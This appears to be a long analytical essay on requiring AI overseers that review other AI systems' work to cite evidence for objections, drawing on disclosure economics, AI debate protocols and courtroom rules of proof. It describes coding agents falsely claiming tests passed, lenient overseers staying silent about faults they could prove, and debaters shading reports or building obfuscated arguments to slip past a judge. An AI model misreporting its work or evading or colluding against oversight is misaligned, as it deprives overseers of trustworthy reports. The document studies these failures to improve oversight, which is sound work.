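# Requiring AI overseers to ground every objection in cited evidence

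## What the citation rule asks of an AI overseer

An AI overseer is an AI model that reviews the output or conduct of another AI system and reports faults in it. Experimenters often call such a model a judge, and software companies tend to call it a reviewer. Some overseers use free-form judgment and may object on any ground, with or without a source. Others follow a citation rule, under which an objection counts only if it points to a passage or record that supports it. The rule is meant to reduce false accusations and let a third party check the remaining objections easily. However, some real harms may leave no trace in anything the overseer could cite.

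### Why AI systems review other AI systems

Companies use AI to review code mostly because there is too much for people to read. At OpenAI, an automated reviewer checks every pull request, which is a proposed change to a program that colleagues inspect before it goes in. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), this is because AI systems soon produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, and describes an AI reviewer that runs on nearly every change. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, covered in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI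 code review, so the figure deserves some caution.

Adding an AI overseer does not by itself clear the backlog. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This is a correlation, and the teams with the worst backlogs may have been the first to try AI review. But it fits the fact that somebody has to read each objection and decide whether it is right.

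Safety testing has the same problem of volume. Anthropic built a tool called Petri, in which one model holds long test conversations with another and a judge model scores the transcripts, because the range of possible behaviors far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its own evaluations for agents that had cheated. People then validated each case of successful cheating that the model reported. Requiring an overseer to cite evidence is supposed to make this kind of checking easier.

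### What a review contains

What the overseer must return varies with the job. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product in which each finding has a severity level, the file and line of the problem, a short description, and a longer account of how the overseer verified it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the Petri judge, which scores each of a list of behaviors from 1 to 10, with a written justification that cites particular messages. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the overseers returned a decision to accept or reject, a confidence rating, a reason, and the evidence they relied on. In all three, the overseer gives a verdict, a reason for it, and a pointer to evidence, which is optional in free-form judgment.

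In a hypothetical case, an AI agent rewrites the application form for a public benefit. It reports that the tests passed, but a line in the session log shows that they were skipped. The new wording also makes applicants without a fixed address give up halfway through the form, and no log, policy or paper mentions this effect.

An overseer can object to the false report by quoting it next to the log line, and anyone with the log can confirm the objection in seconds. The wording is another matter. The overseer can of course quote the wording itself, but the quotation establishes only that the words are on the form. It does not establish that anybody gives up on reading them. A citation *supports* a claim when the cited passage does establish the claim, and here no such passage exists. The harm to these applicants is what the following sections call an unrecorded harm. (Whether an overseer objected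 because of the passage it cites, or attached the passage afterwards, is a separate matter, citation faithfulness.)

Coding agents do sometimes make false reports about tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a judge model that reads real coding sessions, collects the agent's claims about its work, looks for the facts in the transcript, and quotes both. It found severe overselling, which includes claiming success despite a failed or missing check, in 1.8% of the sessions in a public dataset.

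The judge's instructions in that study allow an absence to count as evidence, which is awkward for any citation rule because an overseer cannot quote a line that is not there. If the agent claims that the tests pass but the transcript contains no test run, the claim is unsupported. A reader can search the log to confirm that the run is missing, and since a session log normally contains every command the agent ran, its absence suggests that the agent did not run the tests. This inference fails when the record is incomplete. Chen and colleagues asked overseers to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and some overseers rejected correct recommendations merely because no review confirmed that, say, the service was good, even though customers do not write down everything. A sensible citation rule can therefore allow an objection based on absence, but only where the record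 ought to contain the missing thing.

### What the overseer may cite

The record is all the material an overseer may cite, and it can include different kinds of evidence. One kind is the reviewed work itself, such as a conversation transcript, code, or a session log. This material establishes what happened. To object to the false report about the tests, the overseer needs to cite only the log that contradicts it.

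The overseer can also cite a standard that the work must meet, such as a policy or an instruction. Teams that use Anthropic's reviewer can put a file of rules in their code repository, such as a rule that log lines must not contain email addresses, and the reviewer checks each change against the file. An objection of this sort often needs two citations, one for what the agent did and one for the rule against it. Suppose the agent on the benefits form had skipped the tests and admitted it. The log would prove that it skipped them, but to show that this was a fault, the overseer would also have to cite a written requirement to run tests.

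The remaining kind of evidence is outside literature, which includes encyclopedias, research papers, and archived web pages. It covers general facts that are not in the work or the standard. For example, if a published study of how people without a fixed address cope with official forms had tested similar wording, the overseer might have something to cite after all. Whether a harm is unrecorded therefore depends on what the record contains, and an organization can leave fewer harms unrecorded by writing better policies or admitting more sources.

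It can also let the overseer collect evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the decisive fact may be missing from the text a judge receives, as when somebody must run a piece of code to learn whether it works. A judge that cannot look further has to rely on its prior beliefs, and may penalize a valid approach just because it is new. OpenAI's experience suggests that collecting evidence helps. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a reviewing model access to the whole repository and let it execute code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Running the benefits form would not reveal the second fault, though, because someone has to watch applicants fill in the form to find it.

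### How strictly the rule binds

In its mildest form, the rule is a request in the overseer's instructions to cite evidence, which the overseer may or may not follow. For example, a team using Anthropic's reviewer can instruct it to cite a file and line for every claim about how code behaves.

A stricter form of the rule is to score the citations, so that an uncited objection loses marks but still reaches the reader. In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluator models to give a rating, an explanation and a citation, and had human experts grade each separately. They graded citations by F1, a score that falls when the evaluator cites irrelevant passages or omits needed ones. When GPT-4 rated the faithfulness of customer-service summaries, 96% of its ratings were correct, but its citations scored only 0.28 out of 1. An overseer can evidently be right without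 being able to show why. Scores can also feed into training. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) study citation rubrics as reward signals, and treat calibration of the model that applies the rubric as a precondition.

In the strictest form of the rule, a program discards anything that lacks a citation. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes such a gate for its own text. Each quantitative claim had to point to a verbatim quotation at a stated place in a source, and the program blocked publication until all of them did. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed. A source contradicted one of them, and the other four were broader than their evidence. This result supports using the gate, since a careful author had written the claims after reading the papers. But the author could repair all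 five because each had a source that the claim could be revised to match. An objection about the address wording has no such source, so the gate would remove it.

Automated checks are also limited. Hsu and colleagues filtered their training data by testing whether each citation appeared word for word in the source text. This string matching catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether a real quotation supports the claim attached to it. An overseer that quoted the form's wording as proof that applicants give up would pass the check. A human or machine reader has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, and either can make mistakes.

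### How fact-checking systems handle missing evidence

The most similar well-studied method to citing evidence for an objection is retrieval-augmented fact-checking, in which a program fetches documents and a language model uses them to judge a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one such system stage by stage.

The process starts with a claim, such as that the founder of Acme was born in France. The system searches a store of documents by shared words, similarity of meaning or both, and retrieves up to 40 candidate passages. It selects at most eight for the judge to read. To settle the Acme claim, the judge needs three facts that may be in three places: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. A search on the original claim can easily miss the third fact, because its text shares only the word "France" with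 the claim. The judge then marks each passage as for or against the claim and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information.

In this system, a program checks the judge's verdict before it becomes final. Among other things, it checks that a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" is backed by at least one passage that the judge itself marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This is a citation rule in its strictest form, and it can misfire. One claim in the test was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the judge reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough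 information". That stopped a false verdict from going out, but it also hid that the system had the right answer and the evidence for it.

A verdict of "not enough information" can mean that the store holds no evidence, that the search missed it, that the judge abstained, or that the program overturned the judge's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues looked at 34 claims that received this verdict even though the evidence could settle them as true or false, in a setup where the evidence was easy to find. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and the program overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. The judge was a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters, but both outcomes also occurred with larger judges from several developers.

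An objection can go through the same steps, with the objection as the claim and the record as the store. For the objection "the new wording makes applicants without a fixed address give up", the search returns nothing useful, and a fact-checker would answer "not enough information". If a program discards the overseer's uncited objections, this one disappears, and the review looks the same as if the overseer had found nothing wrong. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A clean review is even weaker evidence of safety when objections have been deleted from it.

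### Counting right and wrong objections

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 rewritten forms, of which 20 contain a fault and 80 are sound. The numbers are invented.

| | Overseer objects | Overseer is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed forms | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound forms | 8 | 72 | 80 |

*Recall* is the share of real faults that the overseer finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its objections that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. A *false alarm* is an objection to sound work. The overseer raises false alarms on 8 of the 80 sound forms, or 10%. *Accuracy* is the share of all forms that it classes correctly, here 88%.

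Accuracy overstates an overseer's skill when most work is sound. Here, an overseer that never objected would score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the success rates on each class, so the overseer in the table gets 85% (the mean of 80% on flawed forms and 90% on sound ones) and one that never objected gets 50%. In one of the datasets that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 66 of 100 claims were false, so answering "refuted" every time would have given an accuracy of 66%. Their system's accuracy was 65.0%. Its balanced accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 25% for the constant answer over the four classes.

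If a citation rule removes six of the eight false alarms in the table, along with four of the 16 correct objections that had no source, precision rises from 67% to 86% and accuracy from 88% to 90%. However, recall falls from 80% to 60% and balanced accuracy from 85% to 79%. Whether the overseer appears to have improved therefore depends on the measure used, and the rule will look like a success in a study that reports only precision.

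Counting by form can also hide missed faults. The benefits form has two faults, and an overseer that caught only the skipped tests would get full credit for rejecting it. Chen and colleagues guarded against a related problem by recording whether an overseer that rejected a flawed recommendation also named the requirement it violated. When work has several faults, each one needs to be counted separately.

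How much recall one should give up for precision depends on costs. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to raise findings that maximize

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a cost. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, on the ground that developers bypass a noisy tool. For reviewers that grade a model during its training they recommend the reverse, since an oversensitive grader annoys nobody. A citation acts on the second term of the formula, because it makes the objection cheaper to verify. The address wording would be expensive to verify, as it takes a trial with applicants, but the harm avoided could be large enough to pay for one. The formula leaves room for an objection like that. A program that discards uncited objections does not, whatever the sum comes to.

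### Skill and suspicion

Recall and false alarms tend to rise together, since an overseer that objects more often will hit more real faults and more sound work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates two things that this hides. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work. The *criterion* is how readily it rejects. With H for the share of flawed work that it rejects and F for the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas are

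d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c, and especially a negative one, means a greater readiness to reject.

Chen and colleagues give a clear example of accuracy falling while overseers' ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones barely changes. They showed five overseers the same recommendations and evidence, and varied only the account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. Pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one, but d′ hardly moved (2.42 to 2.68), and the overseers caught practically every error throughout. Accuracy fell because they became more willing to object. The criterion shifted from −0.94 to −1.58, and false alarms rose from 39% to 60% of correct recommendations.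 The test had only 19 tasks, the evidence that revealed the errors was always in view, and two of the five models barely reacted, but it is still a convincing demonstration that accuracy can mislead.

By the same calculation, the invented citation rule above raises d′ from 2.12 to 2.21 and c from 0.22 to 0.85. Nearly all of the gain in precision therefore comes from the overseer objecting less often rather than judging better. If real citation rules behave like this, telling the overseer to object only when fairly sure might be a simpler way to achieve much the same, although it would not give the reader a passage to check.

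### The question in two parts

Under the rule, the overseer's objections might be right more often than caution alone would make them, and a third party might need less effort to check them. The rule should work well on faults like the false report about the tests.

The citation rule also keeps an overseer from raising some objections. Some of these would have been false alarms, and losing them does no harm, but others would have been about the applicants who gave up. The rule's effect on these missing objections is much harder to study than its effect on the objections the overseer does make. To test an overseer on the skipped tests, an experimenter needs a log and a person to compare it with the quotation. To test it on the address wording, the experimenter has to know about the harm from a source outside the record and keep that source from the overseer.

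## What formal models predict about evidence and silence

In a formal model, the modeler decides which harms exist, so the objections an overseer never makes are as easy to study as the ones it makes. Economists have built such models for sellers who know more than buyers and managers who know more than shareholders. In these models, an informed speaker sends a message and a listener acts on it. Here the speaker is the overseer and the listener is whoever reads the review. Several of the models' assumptions don't hold for an AI overseer, but the models still help to work out what a reader can conclude from a review with no objections.

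### Cheap talk and hard evidence

A free-form objection is what economists call cheap talk, a message the speaker can send without direct penalty whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much such a message can convey when the two parties want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the report becomes less precise as the parties' interests diverge.

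Suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants a response equal to the severity, while the overseer wants one 0.1 stronger, a bias of 0.1. Precise reports cannot be credible, because if the reader believed them, the overseer would add 0.1 to each. The overseer can still credibly report whether the severity is below or above 0.3, and the reader responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An overseer facing a fault of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and for any other fault it prefers the honest report. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even these coarse reports stop being credible, and the reader might as well ignore the overseer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the speaker can reveal everything if the parties want the same thing, but that talk conveys no information if one party's gain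 is the other's loss.

The model assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias. Nobody knows an AI overseer's bias that precisely, and it may not stay constant. Chen and colleagues' overseers became more willing to reject when only the account of the assistant's checking changed. An overseer may also have no preference about the outcome and simply make mistakes. Even so, a reader who cannot tell how readily an overseer objects can take its unsupported objections only as a rough signal.

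Hard evidence is a message that the speaker can send only if it is true. In *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), the speaker can tell nothing but the truth, but need not tell all of it. Lipman (2023) gives an example in *Hotelling Lectures*: someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that they can't.

A citation is only partly hard evidence, because a program can verify the quotation but not that it supports the objection. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes a similar distinction between claims a doctor might make to a patient. The doctor can prove a class standing at medical school, but nobody can verify the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because it is unclear what "best" means. The objection "the agent skipped the tests" is like the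 claim about class standing, while "the wording is confusing" is more like the claim to be the best. Attaching a genuine quotation to a vague complaint does not make the complaint verifiable, so it is still cheap talk.

### If every fault had a proof

Grossman imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a true statement such as "at least six", but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can infer that the box holds at most 99 apples, because a seller with 100 would have said so to get the full price. But then a seller with 99 would have spoken up too, and buyers can repeat this reasoning until they conclude that the box is empty. Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may report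 or conceal each of several facts about a product but may not misreport them. As long as the buyer draws sensible conclusions from every report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

An overseer that earns credit for each fault it proves is like the apple seller, with faults in place of apples. If every fault has a proof and the overseer knows every fault, it will prove them all, so a silent review means the work is sound. Anyone who treats a clean review as a guarantee relies on something like this argument.

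However, the argument depends on the overseer's motive. An overseer may want the work to pass, perhaps because it is a copy of the model that produced the work, but it cannot prove that the work has no faults. Lipman notes that a person with $20 can prove they have at least $10 by showing it, but can never prove that they have no more hidden. Similarly, an overseer can prove that a form has at least two faults but not that there is no third. A lenient overseer can therefore keep quiet about a fault and give the same review that an honest one gives to sound work. The classic full-disclosure results hold when the speaker's motives are transparent, as *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) points out, but an AI overseer's motives are not transparent.

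Grossman also assumes that an outsider can check every statement for free, that the seller is known to be informed, and that buyers reason correctly. Milgrom concedes that in his model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can verify that statement from an AI overseer, which may have overlooked a fault or never opened the file that contained it.

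Another requirement is a listener who responds to every additional fact. Lipman contrasts this listener with a buyer who can only accept or reject. If the average product is good enough to accept, there is an equilibrium in which the seller proves nothing and the buyer accepts anyway, because even a seller with the best product gains nothing by proving its quality. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) extends the analysis to listeners with any finite number of options. Reviewers often just accept the work or send it back. Once an overseer has proved that the agent working on the benefits form skipped the tests, the form goes back. An overseer rewarded only for the rejection then has no reason to check the wording, but it would have one if it received credit for each fault separately.

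Milgrom also modeled a buyer who can take in only k facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k most favorable. Lipman describes a related model in which a seller can demonstrate just one of a product's many attributes. If the seller picks a good one at random, the buyer learns only that the product has at least one good attribute. If instead the seller always shows the first good one on an agreed list, the buyer also learns that all the earlier ones are bad. A team that wants short reviews could have the overseer go through a fixed checklist and cite the first failure it can prove. The reader would then also learn that the overseer could prove no failure on the earlier items.

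### If the speaker may lack proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep back forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether the manager has a forecast at all. In Lipman's statement of the model, the speaker has perfect proof with probability q and otherwise has none. If v is the value of the speaker's news and v* is what the listener expects after silence, then

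v* = E[v | the speaker has no proof, or v ≤ v*].

Speakers with proof of something better than v* show it. The others keep quiet and blend in with those who have nothing to show.

A small chance that the speaker has no proof is enough to undo much of the unraveling. In the apple example, suppose every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely and half the sellers cannot prove their count. Solving the equation gives a v* of about 41 apples, so a seller who can prove any smaller number stays silent. If nine sellers in ten can prove their count, v* is still about 24, whereas a silent seller's box was empty when every seller had proof.

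Under this requirement, an overseer that wants to find faults stays silent both when the work is sound and when the work is harmful but the overseer has no proof. The problem is worse with a lenient overseer, which can also withhold proof it has. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes the general problem that nobody can verify that a speaker is uninformed, so an informed speaker can pretend to be.

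A more general version of Dye's model suits oversight fairly well. In it, each piece of news has its own disclosure cost, which only the speaker knows. Dye's model is the special case where that cost is either zero or infinite. The speaker discloses when the value of the news, minus the cost, is at least the value the listener would assume after silence. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the general model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. An overseer's disclosure costs vary too. Quoting a log line takes almost no effort, running the code takes some computing time, and a trial with applicants who have no fixed address could take weeks. The overseer may therefore leave out serious faults that are hard to prove as well as minor ones, so a reader should not assume that whatever it left out was trivial.

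Dye's speaker knows what it is hiding, but an AI overseer may not. It may have the decisive passage in its context and fail to notice what it means. Dye's listener also knows q, whereas the reader of an AI review would need to know how often real harms leave no proof. That is hard to estimate from a record that does not contain such harms.

### Partial proof and a rival speaker

A second speaker with opposite interests can make up for much missing proof. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that "surprisingly little provability is needed" in that case, because one of the speakers will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion.

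Lipman gives an example with two lawyers. The first wants the judge to award large damages and has no evidence. The second wants small damages and has weak evidence, since she can only pick a single figure and prove that the damages do not equal it. The first lawyer names a figure, and then the second names her own. If the second lawyer refutes the first figure, the judge accepts hers. Otherwise, the judge accepts the first. If the first lawyer exaggerates, the second refutes the claim and gets the low award she wants. So the first lawyer names the true figure, which nobody can refute, and the judge reaches the right answer without knowing which lawyer wants which outcome.

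This arrangement is nearly the reverse of a citation rule, because only the reply to an accusation needs evidence. On the benefits form, the overseer could say without proof that the new wording drives some applicants away. The agent that wrote the form would then have to answer with evidence, such as completion rates for those applicants, so the harm would at least be considered.

The example works because the second lawyer can refute any false figure. If nobody has collected completion rates, the agent cannot refute a false accusation, so the accusation stands. When little evidence has been recorded, reversing the burden of proof therefore replaces missed harms with false alarms. The speakers must also have conflicting interests, which is doubtful when the same AI agents write and review the code, as they do at many of the organizations in Kerner's survey. Finally, the speakers must take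 turns, because the scheme fails if both lawyers make their claims at once.

### The chance of harm after silence

A reader can put a number on silence without assuming anything about motives. Let p be the chance that a piece of work is harmful, r the chance that a harm leaves a trace the overseer could cite, and s the chance that the overseer finds and reports a trace when there is one. Let f be the false-alarm rate. Under a strict citation rule the overseer objects to harmful work only if the trace exists and it finds it, which has probability rs. It therefore stays silent on harmful work with probability 1 − rs and on sound work with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule then gives

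P(harm | silence) = p(1 − rs) / [p(1 − rs) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

In an invented example, a capable overseer (s = 0.9) that never raises a false alarm (f = 0) reviews 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 are harmful (p = 0.10).

| Chance that a harm leaves a trace (r) | Harms found | Harms missed | Silent reviews | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 19 | 919 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 955 | 5.8% |
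| 0.2 | 18 | 82 | 982 | 8.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

When most harms leave a trace, a clean review cuts the risk to about a fifth of its previous level. When few do, a clean review barely lowers the risk, even though the overseer is just as capable. A perfect overseer (s = 1) would reduce the risk remaining after a clean review from 2.1% to 1.1% in the first row, but only from 8.4% to 8.2% in the third. When few harms leave a trace, a team would do better to enlarge the record than to use a stronger overseer.

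The value of r also depends on the kind of harm. It is close to 1 for a false report about tests and close to 0 for wording that makes people give up on a form. One clean review can therefore be strong evidence that the agent ran the tests but almost no evidence that the form treats applicants well. A single verdict of "no issues found" does not show this difference, so an overseer would be more informative if it listed the kinds of harm it could have proved.

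False alarms also affect what silence means. If f is greater than rs, the overseer objects more often to sound work than to harmful work, so silence is evidence of harm. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.3, the chance of harm after a clean review is 11.5%, higher than before the review. A citation rule with few false alarms at least avoids this problem.

### When the rule pays

Whether to adopt the rule depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the rule lowers recall from R₀ to R₁ and the false-alarm rate from f₀ to f₁. Let M be the cost of missing a harm and A the cost of a false alarm. For each piece of work, the rule saves (1 − p)(f₀ − f₁)A in false alarms and loses p(R₀ − R₁)M in additional misses. It comes out ahead when

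M / A < (1 − p)(f₀ − f₁) / [p(R₀ − R₁)].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule lowers recall from 0.8 to 0.6 and the false alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.05, with p = 0.10. Among 1,000 pieces of work, it prevents 225 false alarms and lets through 20 more harms. The rule is therefore better unless a miss is more than 11.25 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold rises as harm becomes rarer, so the rule looks best where harm is rare. The threshold is about 124 if one piece of work in 100 is harmful, and 1.25 if half are.

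A citation also makes correct objections quicker to check, which this calculation doesn't include. Suppose that a false alarm does no harm beyond the time spent checking it, and that a cited objection takes a quarter as long to check as an uncited one. Without the rule, people spend the full time on each of 350 objections, and with it they spend a quarter of that time on each of 105. The rule then saves the time of about 324 full checks, and the threshold rises from 11.25 to about 16.

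These numbers favor the rule because they assume that it improves the overseer's judgment as well as making it more cautious, raising the sensitivity d′ from 1.37 to 1.90. If d′ stayed the same and the overseer only became cautious enough to lower false alarms to 0.05, its recall would fall to about 0.39. The added caution would then do more harm than good if a miss were more than about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The experiments on AI overseers can test whether real citation rules raise d′.

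M should be the cost of the harms that the rule lets through, which may be worse than average. The overseer had no citation for any of the 20 additional misses. If harms without a trace tend to fall on people who never appear in logs, such as applicants who close the page and don't come back, an average over recorded faults will understate M.

### Flaws without short proofs

How likely a flaw is to leave a citable trace depends partly on its logical form. One passage is enough to refute a claim that something never happened. If the agent says it skipped no tests, one log line showing a skipped test proves it wrong. An overseer that objects that something is missing has no such line to quote. Checking the objection means searching the whole record, which is practical for a session log but not for the research literature. An omission is easier to prove when a standard lists what the work must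 contain. If a policy required every form to offer an option for people without a fixed address, the overseer could cite the policy and the form's short list of fields.

Some flaws can't be found in any single part of the work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent doing social science that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then chooses the most surprising one to analyze. Each statistic may be correct, but the flaw is in how many the agent tried before choosing. A reviewer therefore has to show the whole set of attempts, and can't do so if the agent kept no log of them.

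*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a mathematical model of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge with less time or ability than they have. In the model, a debater must report a probability at each step, and it shades each report by an amount too small to dispute. The debater can still win, and the verdict can still be correct, but its reports pass the judge information about a matter outside the debate. The total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to test for discrepancies that persist over a window of many rounds. An overseer could catch slanted writing in the same way, by counting instances across a hundred passages. A citation rule that accepts only single passages would exclude that count, so the rule should also accept calculations that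 others can rerun.

### Errors that nobody can locate

A flaw can also have a short proof that nobody can find. Debate is supposed to help with this by narrowing a dispute until it is easy to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large code change. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A human can then settle the objection by checking the version number, which is quick and doesn't require reading the code change.

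The *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to work by Barnes in 2020, is that a dishonest debater can prevent this narrowing. For example, a debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. The debater splits the smaller numbers into intervals and asserts, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Both sides can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one assertion is false. But to identify a false assertion, the honest side would have to find a factor, and no efficient method for that is known. In the silence formula, r is 1 and s is practically 0.

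Here the honest side could cite the test, which refutes the conclusion without locating the mistake, and a citation rule should allow such objections. But often no test is available. When people debated physics questions in Barnes's experiments, dishonest debaters could build long arguments in which an equally expert opponent could not find the bad step. The opponent could say only that something was probably wrong somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so a judge learns very little from the complaint.

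Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by having the critic state its doubt as a probability. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong and states whether the probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one, and the prover's reward is proportional to the size of the errors it exposes. Suppose there are ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if it does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to 0.01, so it earns almost no reward. An honest estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without identifying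 the faulty step.

The price is that some correct arguments lose as well. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that rests on a two-thirds majority of published studies has ρ = 4. A chain of 50 steps that must all be true has ρ = 50. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong, because it cannot tell them apart, and so it accepts some false alarms in order to avoid being fooled. The general guarantee is also expensive. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which exceeds a billion for ten. (The theorem in the first preprint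 rested on a faulty definition of stability, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, and it makes it easier for the critic to cite something. The critic may either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one subclaim to dispute. Suppose the prover claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, and that the conclusion is true only if a majority do. If the conclusion is false, the prover must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random among the papers the prover counted then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one of these, and ten independent picks have at least about a 94% chance. If the prover instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper overturns the majority, and the critic might have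 to check all 50 to find it. But the protocol lets the critic win by showing that the claim is this fragile. The critic can therefore cite a bad paper in the first case and the structure of the prover's argument in the second.

Honesty is also each side's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other side does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could not guarantee this. But the work required grows with the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, one honest attempt may have only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

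All these debate protocols assume that a human can answer the last question correctly. In the benefits form example, the claim that the new wording harms nobody would split into claims about different groups of applicants, and a good critic would soon reach the claim that people without a fixed address can finish the form. The judge can read the whole form and still not know whether those applicants finish it.

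## How courts tie objections to a record

Courts have more experience than most institutions with rules that resemble a citation requirement. A judge, like an AI overseer, often cannot observe the disputed fact, but must still rule for one side. Over several centuries, lawyers have worked out what an accuser must point to, which side loses when the evidence is insufficient, and what a gap in the records proves.

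Law is a better guide to which distinctions matter, and to how rules of proof go wrong, than to how many errors a rule prevents. No legal system has assigned cases at random to different rules of proof, and a court seldom learns afterwards whether its verdict was true. Even simple effects are hard to isolate. In 1986 the US Supreme Court issued three decisions that many lawyers expected to help judges end civil cases without a trial, through summary judgment. Cecil, Eyre and colleagues (2007), in *A Quarter-Century of Summary Judgment Practice in Six Federal District Courts*, found that the share of cases with a request for summary judgment had already risen from about 12% in 1975 to 17% in 1986. After allowing for changes in the mix of cases, they found no sign that the decisions had made a difference.

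### Admissibility, sufficiency and weight

The judge decides whether a jury may hear a piece of evidence (*admissibility*) and whether the evidence as a whole would allow a reasonable jury to reach a given finding (*sufficiency*). The jury decides how persuasive the evidence is (*weight*).

A citation rule can work at any of these levels. It governs admissibility if a program deletes uncited objections before anyone reads them. It governs sufficiency if a person sees every objection but an uncited one cannot by itself send the work back. It governs only weight if the reader takes uncited objections less seriously. Much of the case against citation rules is a case against using them to decide admissibility. In the benefits form example, an admissibility rule would delete the objection that the new wording drives away applicants without a fixed address. Under a sufficiency rule, that objection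 would reach somebody who could arrange a trial with applicants.

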